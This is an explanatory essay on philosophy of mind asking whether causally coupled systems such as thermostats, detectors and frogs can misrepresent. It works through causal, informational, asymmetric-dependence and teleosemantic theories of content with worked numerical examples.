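# Can a system that is only causally coupled to its environment get things right or wrong?

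## What does it mean to be causally coupled, and in what ways can something be wrong?

A thermostat, a frog's visual system and a trained robot all respond to their surroundings through chains of cause and effect. Heat bends a strip of metal, a passing shadow makes a nerve cell fire, and light on a camera changes the numbers inside a network. People also describe such systems as getting things right or wrong: the thermostat misjudged the room, the frog took a pellet for a fly, the robot thought the glass door was open. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about whether such descriptions can be literally true of a physical system and, if so, which facts make them true. Some appeal to causes and correlations, others to the history that made the system what it is, the way living things keep themselves going, the purposes of makers and users, or the rules of a community.

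A cause produces its effect, and a stone cannot fall incorrectly. To call something right or wrong is to measure it against a standard, and it is not obvious where a standard could come from if the system is related to the world only by cause and effect.

### Coupling

The term "coupling" comes from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that describes how systems change over time. It usually does this with differential equations, which give the rate at which a quantity is changing at each moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, the behaviours of two things are coupled when the equation for one contains a term for the other. A common example is the centrifugal governor on a steam engine. Its weighted arms spin with the engine and rise as it speeds up, which closes the valve that feeds the engine steam, so the arms and the engine's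 speed affect each other. Physicists also count one-way influence as coupling. *Detection of coupling in Duffing oscillator systems* (2021) calls the two systems in this case "driving" and "driven". The two-way case, in which the state of each system affects how the other changes, matters most for minds and machines.

A household thermostat is about the simplest device with this structure. Inside it a metal strip bends as it warms. Below 20 °C the strip closes a switch and the heater runs; at 20 °C or above the switch opens and the heater stops. Suppose that somebody has put a lamp beside the thermostat, and that the lamp keeps the strip 3 °C warmer than the air in the room. Two equations describe what happens:

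$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -a\,(T - T_{out}) + b\,h(S)$$

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,(T + w - S)$$

T is the temperature of the room and S the temperature of the strip, both in degrees Celsius, and t is time in hours. The left-hand side of each equation is the rate of change of that temperature. In the first equation, the room loses heat to the outside, which is at a temperature T_out of 5 °C, and the constant a (0.2 per hour) sets how fast. The heater adds b, 4 °C per hour, whenever it runs. The switch is h(S), which equals 1 when S is below 20 and 0 otherwise. In the second equation, the strip's temperature moves towards T + w, where w is the lamp's contribution, 3 °C with the lamp on and 0 °C with it off. The constant k sets how fast the strip responds. At 12 per hour, the strip closes nearly two thirds of any gap in five minutes.

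The room and the strip are coupled because S appears in the room's equation and T appears in the strip's. The strip responds to the difference between two temperatures, a pattern that *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) calls diffusive coupling. The lamp drives the strip but isn't coupled to it, because neither temperature affects the lamp.

The room is at 20 °C when the lamp is switched on. The strip warms towards 23 °C, so the heater stays off and the room begins to cool by 3 °C an hour. After a little over an hour, the room is at about 17 °C and the strip is back at about 20 °C, so the heater comes on. At 17 °C the room loses 2.4 °C an hour and the heater adds 4 °C an hour, so the room warms until the strip passes 20 °C and the heater turns off again. The swings shrink, and the room settles near 17 °C with the heater running about 60 per cent of the time.

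A system is *merely* coupled to its surroundings if its full description mentions only causes, correlations and dispositions, and no purpose, meaning or rule. The two equations are such a description. They cover what the strip does at 20 °C and what it would do at 25 °C, but not the fact that anybody wants a warm room. The word "only" restricts the vocabulary of the description and leaves open whether purposes and meanings are something over and above causes. Many philosophers hope that they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys theories that are mostly meant to show how being about something can derive from facts that are not mental at all. Anyone who attempts this still has to say which causal facts make one thing be about another, and why those facts do.

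Physicists' use of the word "rule" can be confusing here. According to the abstract of *Coupling functions* (2017), a review of the mathematics of interaction, these functions "prescribe the physical rule specifying how an interaction occurs". Nothing can break a rule of that sort. If the room cools faster than the first equation allows, the equation is false, for example because it omits a draught, and the room has done nothing wrong. A standard, by contrast, still holds when something falls short of it.

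### Four complaints about a cold room

The household, sitting at 17 °C, will say that something is wrong. There are at least four things they might mean.

Someone who says a system has gone wrong might mean that a part is broken. A part malfunctions when it fails to do what it has the function of doing, and it can keep that function after losing the capacity to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pineal gland that still has the function of secreting melatonin when internal damage prevents it from doing so. In the thermostat, every part passes inspection. The strip is at 20 °C, it bends as it should at that temperature, and the switch opens. One could argue that the strip's function is to track the temperature of the room, in which case it is failing, even though a repairer would find nothing to fix. Whether a part is malfunctioning therefore depends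 on what we decide its function is.

Or they might mean that the heating has not done its job. A behaviour has a success condition, which is the outcome that must occur for it to succeed. If that outcome is a room at 20 °C, the heating has failed by three degrees, and we can say so without deciding whether anything inside the thermostat represents that outcome.

People who complain that the thermostat "thinks" the room is warmer than it is are accusing it of inaccuracy. Only a state with content can be inaccurate. A state's content is how it represents the world as being or, for some states, the outcome it directs the system to bring about. A state with content has a correctness condition, which is how the world must be for the state to be accurate. When the world does not meet that condition, the state misrepresents it. If the bend in the thermostat's strip has the content that the room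 is at 20 °C, it misrepresents a room at 17 °C, but if its content concerns only the strip's own temperature, it is accurate.

Finally, they might be accusing somebody of breaking a rule. Perhaps the lease forbids lamps near the thermostat, or requires the landlord to keep the flat at 18 °C. A breach needs a rule in force and a party bound by it, and the strip is not a party to the lease.

In practice, the four complaints don't always apply together. Suppose the strip's function is to bend with its own temperature, success is a room at 20 °C, the strip's state represents the room's temperature, and the only rule is a clause in the lease that forbids the tenant to touch the dial.

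| What happens | Malfunction? | Failure? | Inaccuracy? | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp warms the strip and the room sits at 17 °C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The strip has jammed in its 20 °C position, on a mild day when the room happens to be at 20 °C | Yes | No | No | No |
| The lamp is off and it is −10 °C outside; the heater never stops, and the room gets no warmer than 10 °C | No | Yes | No | No |
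| The lamp is on, and the tenant turns the dial up to 23 °C to make up for it; the room sits at 20 °C | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The third case follows from the first equation. At 10 °C, the room is 20 degrees warmer than the outside air and loses 4 °C an hour, the most the heater can supply. In the fourth case, the tenant has broken the lease and the strip is off by three degrees, but everyone is warm.

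Every "yes" and "no" in the table depends on the stipulations, which are not in the equations. Suppose a second house has the same room, heater, constants and lamp, but its owner stores wine in the room and wants it at 17 °C. The thermostat has no dial, so she hung the lamp beside it on purpose. The temperature falls from 20 °C to 17 °C along exactly the same curve in both houses, but this is a failure in the first house and a success in the second.

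The number 20 inside h(S) is the temperature at which the contacts part, which doesn't by itself make it a target. Water has a boiling point too, but a pan of water that never gets past 90 °C hasn't failed at anything unless somebody wanted it to boil. (Control engineers call a regulator's target its set point; whether a set point is ever more than a fact about a switch is a separate question.) If the dynamics favour any number, it is 17, because the room returns to that temperature after someone opens a window. But if the standard is wherever the system ends up, a lamp could never make the system miss it.

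Researchers who build artificial creatures also separate the equations that govern a system's behaviour from the standard used to judge it. Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) analyses an agent with fourteen simulated neurons that slides left and right under falling objects and senses them along seven rays. An evolutionary algorithm tuned its connections so that it would catch circles and avoid diamonds. The equations of motion contain positions, neural states and sensory inputs. The score, which rewards closeness to circles and distance from diamonds, is a separate formula that the algorithm used to choose among candidate agents. The best agent scored an average of 97.08 per cent over 10,000 random trials. Yet it always catches a diamond that falls exactly over its centre, because its body, surroundings and network are all symmetrical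 and nothing pushes it to one side. The equations make this catch inevitable, but it is a mistake according to the score.

Earlier, in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, Beer (1995) had said more generally that an agent fits its environment when the path the two take together satisfies "a given constraint". This definition is sensible for an engineer, but it leaves open who or what gives the constraint.

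### Which way the fit runs

Suppose that a thermometer on the wall of the 17-degree room reads 20, and that the thermostat is also set to 20. Both numbers differ from the room's temperature by the same amount, but we fix the first mismatch by correcting the thermometer and the second by warming the room. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should match the world, so it is false when the two disagree. The world should match a desire or a command, so a mismatch leaves the desire or command unsatisfied but doesn't make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes beliefs as true or false, desires as satisfied or not, and motor instructions as correctly or incorrectly executed.

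The metal strip is an awkward case because its bend can be read as either a report or an order, and nothing about the strip's shape favours one reading. Read as a report that the room is warm enough, the bend is inaccurate under the lamp, but read as an order to turn the heater off, it was fully carried out.

Both halves of that account involve a "should", which can express two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm lets people sort cases into proper and defective, and a prescriptive norm also gives someone a reason to comply. A landmine that does not explode when a child steps on it is defective, but no one has any reason to want it to explode. The clause in the lease is prescriptive, at least on the usual view of contracts, because it gives the tenant a reason to leave the dial alone. Philosophers who base their theories of content on biological function generally class functional norms as descriptive,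 though others dispute this.

Standards also differ in where they come from. The thermostat's standard of 20 °C comes from its owner. When the flat passes to the owner with the wine, the same device in the same state goes from failing to succeeding, only because the new owner wants something different. A system's own standard would not change with what people want. The pineal gland seems to be a candidate for having one, since a damaged gland would seem defective even in an animal that no biologist had ever examined.

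A thermostat that lets the pipes freeze really has failed by its owner's standards, but such borrowed standards don't explain how anything comes to have aims or meanings in the first place. The function of a computer's trackpad may come from the intentions of its designer or user, and those intentions are already about something. A theory that explained all aboutness by functions of that kind would be circular.

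### Two questions about representation

Of the four complaints, inaccuracy assumes the most, because something must have content to be inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two things that a theory of content has to explain. The first is representational status, or what makes a state a representation at all, when most physical states are not about anything. The second is content determination, or what gives a representation its particular content.

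The equations that describe a steam governor do little to settle whether it represents anything. Philosophers agree on how the governor works but disagree on this question. Tim van Gelder, who held it up as a model for the mind, denied that it represents anything, while William Bechtel and others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, have argued that it does contain representations.

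Some cells in the visual cortex respond when a bright patch lies next to a dark one. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that such a cell could be representing an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture, since its activity correlates with all three. The thermostat's strip raises the same problem. Its bend correlates with its own temperature, the temperature of the room, and whether the heater is about to run. Whether the strip is wrong under the lamp depends on which of these it represents, if any.

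Status and content are hard to separate, because many philosophers hold that a state that could not misrepresent would not be a representation. On their view, a belief that today is sunny must be the kind of thing that is false when it rains. Anyone who explains what makes the strip's state a representation must therefore also explain how that state could be wrong.

A state can seem wrong about the environment even when it correlates perfectly with it. Baker and colleagues compare a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes with a person who sees normally. The wearer reaches to the left for an object that lies to the right, and it is natural to say that her visual system has misrepresented where the object is. Yet her visual states carry just as much information about the scene as the other person's do. The lamp has a similar effect on the strip. Once the strip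 has caught up with the room, it is always three degrees warmer, so it is at 20 °C while the room is still at 17 °C. Anyone who knew about the lamp could still work out the room's temperature from the strip's as exactly as before.

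## Can causes and correlations alone make room for error?

The simplest way to give the strip's bend a content is to say that it means whatever causes it. Philosophers call this the crude causal theory, on which a type of state represents whatever reliably causes states of that type. If horses reliably cause a certain pattern of firing in a brain, that pattern means "horse". Hardly anyone accepts the theory in this form, but most causal theories of meaning start from it. Jerry Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) compares it with the older idea that representations resemble what they represent. A portrait represents its sitter but the sitter doesn't represent the portrait, even though each resembles the other. Resemblance also can't distinguish between two tigers that look alike, even if only one of them left a given set of tracks. A causal theory handles both cases without assuming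 any meaning at the outset, but it has trouble accounting for mistakes.

### How a mistake becomes part of the meaning

A detector at the edge of a field fires when a horse goes past. Now and then a cow at dusk sets it off as well, and we would like to say that the detector is then wrong. The crude causal theory rules this out:

1. The firing means whatever reliably causes it.
2. If the firing means "horse", it can be false only when something other than a horse causes it.
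3. Cows at dusk do cause it, and in the same conditions they would do so again.
4. By step 1, then, cows at dusk belong to what the firing means.
5. So the firing means "horse or cow at dusk", and a cow at dusk makes that true.

The problem in the cow example arises for any detector whose meaning is fixed only by what sets it off. Anything that sets it off becomes part of what it means, so it can never fire falsely. Fodor's paper made this problem famous, and philosophers call it the disjunction problem because the meaning becomes a list joined by "or".

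Robert Cummins argues in *Covariance II*, a chapter of his book *Meaning and Mental Representation*, that any cause becomes reliable once we describe the circumstances in enough detail. So even if cows rarely set the detector off, that doesn't rule them out as a reliable cause, since this cow, at this distance and in this light, would set it off every time. Some mistakes are also systematic. A person who always takes shrews for mice is wrong every time she meets a shrew, and a theory of error should account for this.

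If meaning depends only on causes and correlations, misses don't count as errors either. Suppose a horse passes in thick fog and the detector stays silent. A theorist who wants the firing to mean "horse", and not just "brown horse" or "horse on a clear day", has to require that all horses cause it. But then a horse that doesn't cause it is evidence that the firing meant something narrower all along.

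### The calculation

Suppose we watch the detector in 200 cases.

| | Horse | Cow at dusk | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Detector silent | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Information theory offers a standard measure of how well one thing correlates with another. It starts from how uncertain we are about a yes-or-no question. If the probability of "yes" is p, the uncertainty in bits is

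$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Our uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The information the detector gives us about the question is our uncertainty before we look at the detector minus our average uncertainty afterwards.

Take the question "Is there a horse?" There was one in 95 of the 200 cases, so p is 0.475 and the uncertainty is 0.510 + 0.488 = 0.998 bits. If the detector fires, the probability of a horse rises to 0.95, which leaves 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits. If it is silent, there is certainly no horse, which leaves 0 bits. The detector fires half the time, so the average that remains is 0.143 bits:

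$$I(\text{horse}) = 0.998 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.286 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0\right) = 0.855 \text{ bits}$$

Now take the question "Is there a horse or a cow at dusk?" The answer was yes in 100 of the 200 cases, so the uncertainty is exactly 1 bit. A firing settles the question, and so does silence:

$$I(\text{horse or cow at dusk}) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0\right) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

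The detector made five mistakes if its firing means "horse", and none if it means "horse or cow at dusk". The firing correlates better with the second reading, the one with no mistakes. Fodor says causal theories have a "principle of charity" built in, because they assign each state the content it correlates with best. A worse detector would also be counted as making no mistakes. If it had fired for 60 horses and 40 cows, its firing would carry only about 0.40 bits of information about horses, but still exactly 1 bit about horses or cows at dusk.

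Nobody classifies animals as "horse or cow at dusk", and one theory excludes such categories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) is limited to natural kinds. On this theory, a term in someone's language of thought means the kind whose members trigger it in the largest share of that person's encounters with them. We can apply the same test to the detector. Suppose that 45 of the silent cases were cows in daylight. Then horses set it off 95 times out of 95 and cows 5 times out of 50, so its firing means "horse" and the five dusk firings are false. But if no cow ever walks past in daylight, cows set it off 5 times out of 5 and tie with horses. Whether a dusk firing was a mistake would then depend on whether other cows had walked past in daylight. The theory also leaves out the thermostat, because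 "20 °C or above" isn't a natural kind.

### Why information cannot be false

Fred Dretske, one of the Wisconsin philosophers in Fodor's title, gave a careful account of the relation that causal theories rely on. The bits above are averages over many signals, and he thought we could not learn from an average what a particular signal is about. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) restates the definition from his 1981 book. A signal r carries the information that s is F when the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone, where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol, given the gauge's reading, is 1.

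The relation also has to be lawful. If my phone rings whenever yours does, but only by coincidence, my phone carries no information about yours.

On this definition, none of the detector's firings carries the information that there is a horse, not even the 95 that horses caused, because the probability of a horse given a firing is only 0.95. Every firing does carry the information that there is a horse or a cow at dusk, because the probability of that given a firing is 1. Every firing also carries other information, such as that there is an animal. In his book, Dretske took a state's content to be the most specific information it carries, but the most specific of these candidates is the disjunction.

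Dretske's definition of information makes false information impossible. If a detector's firing carried the information that there was a horse, the probability of a horse given a firing would be 1, and the detector would never fire without one. A single firing at a cow would therefore show that no firing had carried that information, rather than that this one had carried false information. Dretske was content with this result, and said that misinformation is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

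Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought that Dretske was wrong to insist on a probability of 1. Lowering the requirement to 0.9 seems to make room for error, since all 100 firings would carry the information that there was a horse, five of them falsely. Dretske had three reasons for refusing to lower it. A signal could make F and G each 0.91 probable while leaving their conjunction below 0.9, so it would carry the information that F and that G, but not that F and G. Information could also get lost from one copy to the next, because if C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A less than 0.9 probable. And someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones doesn't yet know that it is red, even though the probability that it is red is 0.94.

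Whoever picks the threshold also decides how many mistakes the detector has made, since five firings are false at a threshold of 0.9 and none are at 0.96. Even at 0.9, each firing carries the information "horse or cow at dusk", so we would need some other reason to treat "horse" as its meaning.

A related problem is that k, the receiver's knowledge, already has content, so it can't help explain where content comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske had to modify the definition to refer instead to background or "channel" conditions. For the thermostat, one of these could be the absence of a lamp. But then putting a lamp beside the thermostat makes the strip stop indicating the room's temperature at all, rather than indicate it falsely.

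### Fixing the content during a learning period

Dretske knew that beliefs can be false, and his book offered an account of how they get their content from information. While someone is learning a concept, a teacher makes sure that the right conditions produce the right internal state. The information that the state comes to carry during this training fixes its content. Later, other things can trigger the state, but it keeps that content.

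Suppose, then, that a trainer shows our detector 95 horses in good light until it fires at each of them. The trainer leaves, five cows pass at dusk, and the detector fires at them too. Since training fixed the content of its firing as "horse", the detector has made five mistakes.

Fodor first objected that learning has no clear end, so it is a strange basis for the difference between truth and falsity, and that on this view a state nobody learned could never be false. His main objection is that the detector would also have fired during training if a cow had passed at dusk. Training therefore tied the firing to horses or cows at dusk, not to horses alone, even though the trainer happened not to bring any cows.

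Dretske could not easily dismiss this as a mere possibility, because his own account depends on such possibilities. He held that if two different liquids on a planet would both trigger someone's "water" thoughts, those thoughts are about either liquid, even if she learned the word from samples of only one. (Saul Kripke's argument about rules also turns on how little a learner's dispositions settle.)

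The natural reply is that the trainer would have corrected the detector for firing at a cow but not for firing at a horse. Fodor agrees that this separates the two cases, but says that the distinction now depends on the trainer's intentions, so the detector's content comes from someone who already had thoughts about horses.

The difficulty remains even if we describe correction as a causal process without mentioning intentions, as when a device weakens the detector's response whenever an animal moos. Suppose the trainer is short-sighted and takes cows at dusk for horses, so she would not correct the detector for firing at one. If her actual dispositions to correct the detector fix its content, then the content is again "horse or cow at dusk", and firing at a cow at dusk is accurate. To count it as a mistake, we have to appeal to what she was trying to teach.

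### Fixing the content under ideal conditions

Another approach does not rely on the teacher and instead looks for circumstances in which only the right things cause the state. In daylight, only horses set the detector off, so perhaps the content of its state is whatever causes that state in daylight. If so, the detector is wrong when it fires at dusk and there is no horse.

We still need a reason why daylight, rather than gloom, determines what the detector represents. The reason can't be that daylight is common, since on a northern farm in winter most animals may pass in the gloom. Nor can it be that the detector is right about horses in daylight, since that assumes the content we are trying to explain.

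Fodor thought our confidence about which conditions are normal comes from knowing what a device is for. If corrosion on a voltmeter's terminals makes it read zero, we say it misrepresents the voltage, not that it correctly reports "either no voltage or corroded terminals", because people make voltmeters to measure voltage. He contrasted this with a coin in his pocket. Its diameter varies with the air temperature if his body temperature stays fixed, and with his body temperature if the air temperature stays fixed. Nothing about the coin makes one temperature what it represents and the other a background condition.

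Stampe used tree rings as an example of something that represents without having a purpose. In normal weather a tree adds one ring a year, so the rings represent its age. Suppose that wood-boring insects leave extra marks that look like rings. Fodor asks why these should represent the tree's age, even if ordinary rings do, when they could accurately represent the work of insects. Similarly, even if the detector's firing means "horse" in daylight, it could mean "horse or cow" at dusk. A theorist who specifies ideal conditions must still explain why a signal has the same meaning in other conditions.

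In 1984, Fodor's reply was to accept purposes, provided that they were natural and didn't depend on anyone's intentions. If a mechanism's function is to produce a state only when there is a horse, the state can still mean "horse" when a cow triggers it, because the mechanism was supposed to respond to horses. Dretske later turned to functions too. This approach openly adds a standard to the causes. Fodor acknowledged that it also requires any belief formed in normal circumstances to be true, a drawback he thought might be acceptable.

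### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor soon made a bolder proposal, which does without teachers, ideal conditions and purposes. He published it in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in *A Theory of Content* (1990). He argues that errors depend on correct uses and not the other way around. Cows at dusk make a person think "horse" only because horses do, since a cow has to look like a horse to have this effect. If she learned to tell the two apart in poor light, cows would no longer trigger the thought, but horses still would.

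On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a state means "horse" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because horses do, and horses would cause the state whether or not the other thing did.
3. This dependence holds at a single time.

The state's content doesn't include cows because their connection to the state depends on the horses' connection to it. If the state meant "horse or cow", neither connection would depend on the other. Condition 3 excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs, where a bell makes a dog salivate only because food once did, but the dog's saliva doesn't mean "food".

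The theory also covers cases where nobody makes a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of a dog without giving her a false belief. Her thought is still about dogs, not questions. Fodor used the word "robustness" for the way a state keeps its meaning across many different causes.

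Cummins doubts that the dependence is asymmetric. (His example uses mice and shrews, but the same point applies to horses and cows.) A horse affects the person through a certain look, and a cow at dusk has that look too. The connection between an animal and the state can therefore break either between the animal and the look or between the look and the state.

| Where the connection breaks | If horses stop causing the state, do cows at dusk still cause it? | If cows stop causing it, do horses still cause it? |
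|---|---|---|
| Between the look and the state | No | No |
| Between the animal and the look | Yes | Yes |

Fodor needs a row with "no" in the middle column and "yes" in the right-hand column, but neither row has both. He can get both answers by breaking the horse connection in one place and the cow connection in the other. Cummins admits he has no decisive argument against doing this, but he finds it hard to believe that such a pair of conditionals explains why the state means "horse".

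A defender could ask us to imagine the smallest change that would break each connection. The smallest change that would stop a person from mistaking cows for horses is learning to tell them apart, but horses would keep prompting her idea of a horse unless she lost that idea altogether. This seems right about people, but it seems right because we already take her thought to be about horses and expect her to withdraw it when she finds that the animal is a cow. If the dependence holds because of what the state means, it can't also be the source of that meaning, an objection several critics have raised.

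Fodor, whom Cummins quotes, answers that only the reliable correlation between mind and world matters, not the mechanism behind it, so a theorist may appeal to the correlation without explaining how it comes about. Cummins compares this with defining caloric, the fluid people once thought heat was, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. The definition isn't circular, but we learn nothing from it about what caloric is.

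The theory also has trouble with causes that bypass the usual route. An electrode in the right place would produce the "horse" state whether or not horses could, so condition 2 fails. And when two things look exactly alike, each one's ability to trigger a thought depends on the other's. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, anything that stopped one from triggering a thought would have stopped the other, so on this theory the thought could not mean either.

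### Could a thermostat satisfy it?

The thermostat is a good test because we know every cause involved. Suppose first that its open switch means "the room is at 20 °C or above". The lamp can also open the switch, but this counts as an error only if the lamp's effect on the switch depends on the room's effect on it.

The temperature of the room and the warmth of the lamp are two terms in a sum in the equation for the thermostat's strip. Setting the constant k to zero stops both from affecting the strip. Putting the thermostat and the lamp together in an insulated box removes only the room's effect, and taking the lamp away removes only the lamp's. As in Cummins's case, neither effect depends asymmetrically on the other, so the open switch does not mean that the room is warm.

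It does better with "the strip is at 20 °C or above". The room and the lamp both open the switch by warming the strip, and either could stop affecting the strip while a warm strip still opened the switch. The dependence is therefore asymmetric, but it makes the content about the strip instead of the room. When the lamp warms the strip to 20 °C in a room at 17 °C, that content is true, so the open switch does not count as an error.

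The distality problem is the difficulty of saying why a state represents a distant thing and not some nearer link in the causal chain. William Roche and Elliott Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call solving it together with the disjunction problem "the hard problem" for theories that rely only on probabilities. Fodor argued that his theory does not imply that animals' states represent the nearer link. People can recognise a horse by sight, sound or smell, so no single sensation plays the part that the strip's temperature plays in a thermostat, which has only one route. Adams and Aizawa (1997) dispute his reasons in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*.

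Even the content about the strip fails. Someone could prise the contacts apart with a screwdriver, and this would work even if the metal didn't bend with heat. Like the electrode, the screwdriver is a cause that doesn't depend on the strip's temperature, so it violates condition 2. We could weaken the content again and say that the open switch means only "something has pushed the contacts apart". But then every cause of the state fits its content, so the state can never be wrong.

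The horse detector does no better if it responds only to a shape. Horses and cows at dusk both have that shape, so the detector's firing means "that shape", and it made no error when it fired at the five cows.

In a comment on Gualtiero's post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Eric Thomson defended informational theories by pointing out that nobody thinks information is enough for meaning, since thermostats would then be able to think. Asymmetric dependence was supposed to supply what was missing, but it gives a thermostat either no content or content that is always true.

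A detector that changes in response to later inspection would still not meet Fodor's condition. Suppose a camera inspects each animal the next morning, in full daylight, and weakens whatever connection made the detector fire if the animal was a cow. The system now treats horses and cows differently without anyone's help, but it does so overnight, and Fodor's condition concerns what depends on what at a single moment. When a cow sets off the detector at dusk, its effect is as independent of the horses' effect as it was before the camera was added. Over time, the connections that respond to horses survive the morning inspection, and those that respond to cows tend not to. A theory that uses this difference to fix content has to look at the detector's history as well as at the laws that govern it now.

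## Can a history of selection supply a standard that a system may fail to meet?

Natural selection shapes the parts of animals much as the morning inspections shape the horse detector's connections. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and have offspring, so only the pumping explains why we have hearts today. Many philosophers think this is why pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) defends the view that a trait's proper function is "the effect for which it was selected by natural selection". Others call this an etiological function or a selected function.

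### A function that a part cannot perform

On Neander's full definition, an item's function is to do whatever earlier items of the same type did that added to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, how many copies of their genes they and their relatives left behind) and so led natural selection to favour the underlying genes. The definition doesn't mention what the present item does or could do. A heart with a torn valve still has the function of pumping because of what other hearts did long ago.

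An alternative view is that a heart's function is one of its dispositions, meaning something it would do in suitable circumstances. A heart with a badly torn valve has lost the disposition to pump. On this view it has therefore lost the function too, so it isn't malfunctioning, because it no longer has a function to fail at. Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, makes this complaint about nonhistorical definitions in general, arguing that they deal badly with items "not capable of performing their functions".

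Robert Cummins offered a rival account, in which a part's function is whatever it contributes to the activity of a larger system that somebody is analysing. The heart with the torn valve contributes little to circulation, so his followers need another way to say that it is defective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some reply that biology can do without malfunction, and others say that a part functions abnormally when its behaviour is statistically unusual. But then a disease that tore most people's valves would make torn valves normal. Things with a clear function can also fail to perform it most of the time. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau (2016) gives the example of sperm, nearly all of which die without fertilising an egg.

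Selected functions can lapse. The forelimbs of penguins' distant ancestors were once selected for flying, but penguins' flippers don't have the function of flight. Some defenders of the theory therefore count only recent selection, which includes the continual removal of harmful mutations. Some also count processes other than evolution as selection. Papineau and Dretske include learning, and Justin Garson includes processes that retain some things rather than others, even if nothing reproduces. The morning inspections seem to qualify on Garson's definition. The detector's surviving connections are there because they fired at horses, so firing at horses is their function, and they fail to perform it when they fire at a cow.

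A heart that fails to pump isn't wrong about anything, though. Teleosemantics is a family of theories meant to explain content in terms of function, and so inaccuracy in terms of malfunction. They differ on which part's function matters.

### Was the frog's signal false?

When something small and dark moves across a frog's view, its visual system signals the muscles that aim and shoot its tongue, and the frog often catches an insect. But the frog can also snap at a small shadow passing over bare stone and catch nothing.

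Dretske had defined information so strictly that it could never be false. In 1986 he proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A state indicates that something is so when it carries that information. Since parts don't always perform their functions, a state can fail to indicate what it is supposed to. If the frog's signal has the function of indicating food, it was false when the shadow set it off.

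Dretske saw a difficulty in his own example. Some marine bacteria need water with little oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that respond to the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down towards the sediment, where there is hardly any oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where oxygen is scarce. But the magnets indicated this to earlier bacteria only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, so selection favoured them for indicating both. If their function is to indicate the local field, they perform it perfectly even beside the bar magnet.

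Giving the bacteria a light sensor as well would not help, because their inner state could then have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske's solution was to require learning. An animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has no fixed list of nearer signs, so its state can only have the function of indicating the distant thing. Critics doubt that this works, and the requirement also implies that the senses an animal is born with can't misrepresent. In 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, which brought the difficulty back. His theory therefore leaves open whether a frog with one inborn way of finding food made a mistake about the shadow.

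Millikan looks at how the frog uses the signal. She treats every representation as a message between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which acts on it, where selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the machinery of the tongue is the consumer. Her account gives the signal its content in three steps:

1. Find the consumer's function. The tongue's machinery has the function of getting food into the frog, because that is how it helped the frog's ancestors.
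2. Look at the past occasions on which it did so and thereby helped to keep such machinery in existence.
3. Ask what the signal had to correspond to on those occasions for the snap to work. The answer is food at the place and time of the signal.

So the signal's content is "frog food here, now", and the signal is false when a shadow on bare stone triggers it, even if nothing in the frog is broken. Millikan capitalizes "Normal" for the conditions in step 3 because they explain past success and needn't be common.

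Oxygen and gravity were also necessary for a successful snap, but the signal doesn't mean that there is oxygen. Several of Millikan's interpreters explain that oxygen is there whether or not the frog is signalling, so it isn't specific to the signal. Neander raised a harder problem in 1995. A snap doesn't help a frog if the fly is infected or a crow is standing by, so the signal might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that it could mean this only if the visual system had the function of making signals that correspond to such a specific condition, which would require sensitivity to signs of infection and crows. This seems right about frogs, but it makes the signal's content depend partly on what the signal's producer can detect.

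In Papineau's version of the consumer-based account, a consumer responds to a signal with behaviour that has a biological purpose, and the signal represents the condition that ensures that the behaviour will achieve that purpose. One of his examples is vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear the call for "eagle". Suppose that in 100 such calls the callers have seen an eagle 5 times and a cloud or an aeroplane 95 times. A wasted glance reduces a monkey's fitness by 1 unit, and escaping an eagle adds 500. The monkeys gain 5 × 500 = 2,500 units and lose 95, so selection favours the habit. All of the gain comes from the five real eagles. On Papineau's account the call therefore means "eagle" and is false 95 times out of 100, even though it correlates far better with "eagle, cloud or aeroplane".

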